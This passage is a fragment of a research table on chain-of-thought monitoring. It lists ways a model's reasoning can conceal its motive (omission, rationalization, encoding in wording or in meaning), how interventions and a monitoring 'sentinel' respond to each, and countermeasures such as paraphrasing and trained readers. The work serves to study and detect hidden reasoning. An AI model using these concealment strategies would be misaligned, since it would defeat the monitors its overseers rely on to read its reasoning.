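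| Omission of the motive from a CoT that the task needs | Performance falls | Little effect | Zero when the question is about the motive | The same, plus planted causes to identify the motive |
| Rationalization or benign-looking reasoning | Often little effect | Little effect, because the cover story survives | Zero, unless the text misleads the sentinel | Comparison across varied prompts; a stronger monitor that also sees the actions and the rules |
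| Encoding in wording or format | Performance falls if the code is load-bearing | Performance falls if the paraphrase breaks the code | Positive | Paraphrasing before the model continues; a reader with more time or training |
| Encoding in meaning | Performance falls if the code is load-bearing | Little effect | Positive if the sentinel cannot decode it | A reader trained on texts with known outcomes; independent checks of behaviour |
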